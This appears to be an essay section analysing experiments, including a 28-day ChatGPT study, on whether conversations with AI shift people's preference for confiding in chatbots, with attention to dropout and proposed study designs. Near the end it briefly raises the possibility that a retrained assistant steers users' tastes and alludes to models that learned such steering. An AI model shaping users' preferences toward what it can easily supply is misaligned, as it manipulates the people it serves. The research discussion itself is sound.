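Participants' choices before and after a five-minute conversation suggest that talking to an AI did little to increase their preference for one. By the counts that Shi and colleagues report, 67.7% of the AI group and 62.2% of the human group preferred an AI at the start. That share rose by 2.4 points among people who talked to an AI and fell by 16.7 points among those who talked to a person. The comparison is rough because the wording changed slightly, from "another participant" to "a human stranger". Most of the difference between the groups afterward seems to come from people who had expected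 to prefer an AI but found talking to a stranger better than they expected.

Their ratings also support this, because both groups learned something from their conversations. People who talked to the AI rated it 1.07 points more emotionally supportive than they had expected, on a seven-point scale. People who talked to a stranger came to see strangers as less judgemental, by 1.23 points.

Participants rated the AI above the human listener on empathy and enjoyment only if they had already wanted an AI. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the participant had chosen an AI. Outside a laboratory, nearly everyone who talks to an AI about their feelings has chosen to, so a company that measures its users' satisfaction is sampling the people most inclined to be satisfied.

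### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

In a longer study, done in collaboration with OpenAI, researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a person. The results cover 981 people.

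| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Across all participants, the change was 0.12 standard deviations in each direction. After adjusting for starting preferences, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The odds of choosing a person were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, while the open-ended group's decline was not significantly larger than the non-personal group's.

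Shi and colleagues say this shift happened only when conversations turned personal, which is true of the move away from people but not of the move toward AI. The open-ended group moved toward AI almost as far as the personal group did, though emotional support made up only about 10% of its conversations, compared with 43% in the personal group. A few such conversations may be enough to move users toward AI.

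In the same study, people whose assistant more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose an AI at the end. Their odds of doing so were about twice as high for each standard deviation increase in validation. But people who share more problems get more validation, and sharing problems predicted the choice almost as strongly. The transcripts can't be used to determine whether the sharing or the validation came first.

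Random assignment should have produced three similar groups, but the table shows that 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would have chosen an AI before the study began. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. One possible reason is dropout. The study enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981, leaving out those who missed daily tasks or hardly used the chatbot. Someone who dislikes telling a chatbot about their marriage has more reason to quit the personal group than the non-personal one. The third process, leaving, would then have affected an experiment on the second. Adjusting for starting preferences, as Shi and colleagues did, removes part of the problem. It can't account for people who tried the personal conversations, disliked them and left, and whose preference for AI may have fallen.

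Who stays also matters over a year. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, went back to 149 people from a five-week experiment in 2024. Some had used an AI daily for social and emotional purposes, while others had carried on as normal. By the end of the five weeks, the daily users had reported more attachment to the AI. A year later, the study found no detectable difference between the groups in attitudes to AI, dependence on it or loneliness. But with only 69 and 45 people left in the two groups, it could reliably detect only differences above roughly half a standard deviation, far larger than anything in the three-week trial. The 35 who didn't return were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who did. The missing people may well be the ones an assistant affects most, although dropping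 out of a survey isn't the same as giving up a product.

### Learning or drift

Suppose a woman thinks chatbots are cold, talks to one about her divorce and finds it kind. If she goes back, she has learned something true about the service, but she wants the same things from a sympathetic listener as before. Now suppose that after a year of such talks, a stock phrase of sympathy satisfies her as much as a careful answer used to. Her standard has moved toward what the assistant can easily supply, which is the drift that recommender models describe. In both cases, a survey would show that she is more willing to talk to an AI.

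Most of the evidence fits learning. The shifts came quickly, as they should if people are correcting a mistaken expectation. Participants who talked to strangers also revised their views. People who spent 28 days discussing non-personal topics with ChatGPT, from which they could learn little about its skill as a confidant, became no more willing to confide in it. However, nearly half of the people in that study already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so it is a little surprising that they had so much left to learn. The fall in satisfaction with friends is the hardest result to explain as learning, because the friends hadn't changed. That result also comes from a single exploratory measure, the effect was small, and it needs to be replicated.

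To separate learning from drift, researchers could have all participants rate the same set of replies to other people's problems at the start, every month and at the end. Some replies would be careful and occasionally unwelcome, others would be merely pleasant, and none would be labeled by source. Participants who have only learned that the assistant is good will expect more of it but rate these replies as before, while those whose standards have changed will rate the pleasant replies higher, relative to the careful ones, than they did at the start.

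To separate steering from adaptation, researchers could give one group an assistant that stays the same for six months, a second group an assistant that the developer retrains every few weeks on that group's ratings, and a third group no assistant. If tastes moved in the first group but not the third, that would suggest adaptation, and any extra movement in the second would suggest steering. Higher ratings in the second group would be weak evidence of steering, since retraining might have improved the assistant. This is another reason to rely on the fixed replies. The retrained assistant would need close monitoring, given what Williams and Carroll's models learned to do.

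Researchers should pay people who quit the assistant to keep answering the surveys, which is also cheaper than enrolling more people to make up for the missing answers. Detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations takes about 430 people in each group. If only 39% of those enrolled ended up in the analysis, as in the 28-day study, the researchers would have to enrol more than 1,100 per group, and they still would not know what the people missing from the analysis had come to want.
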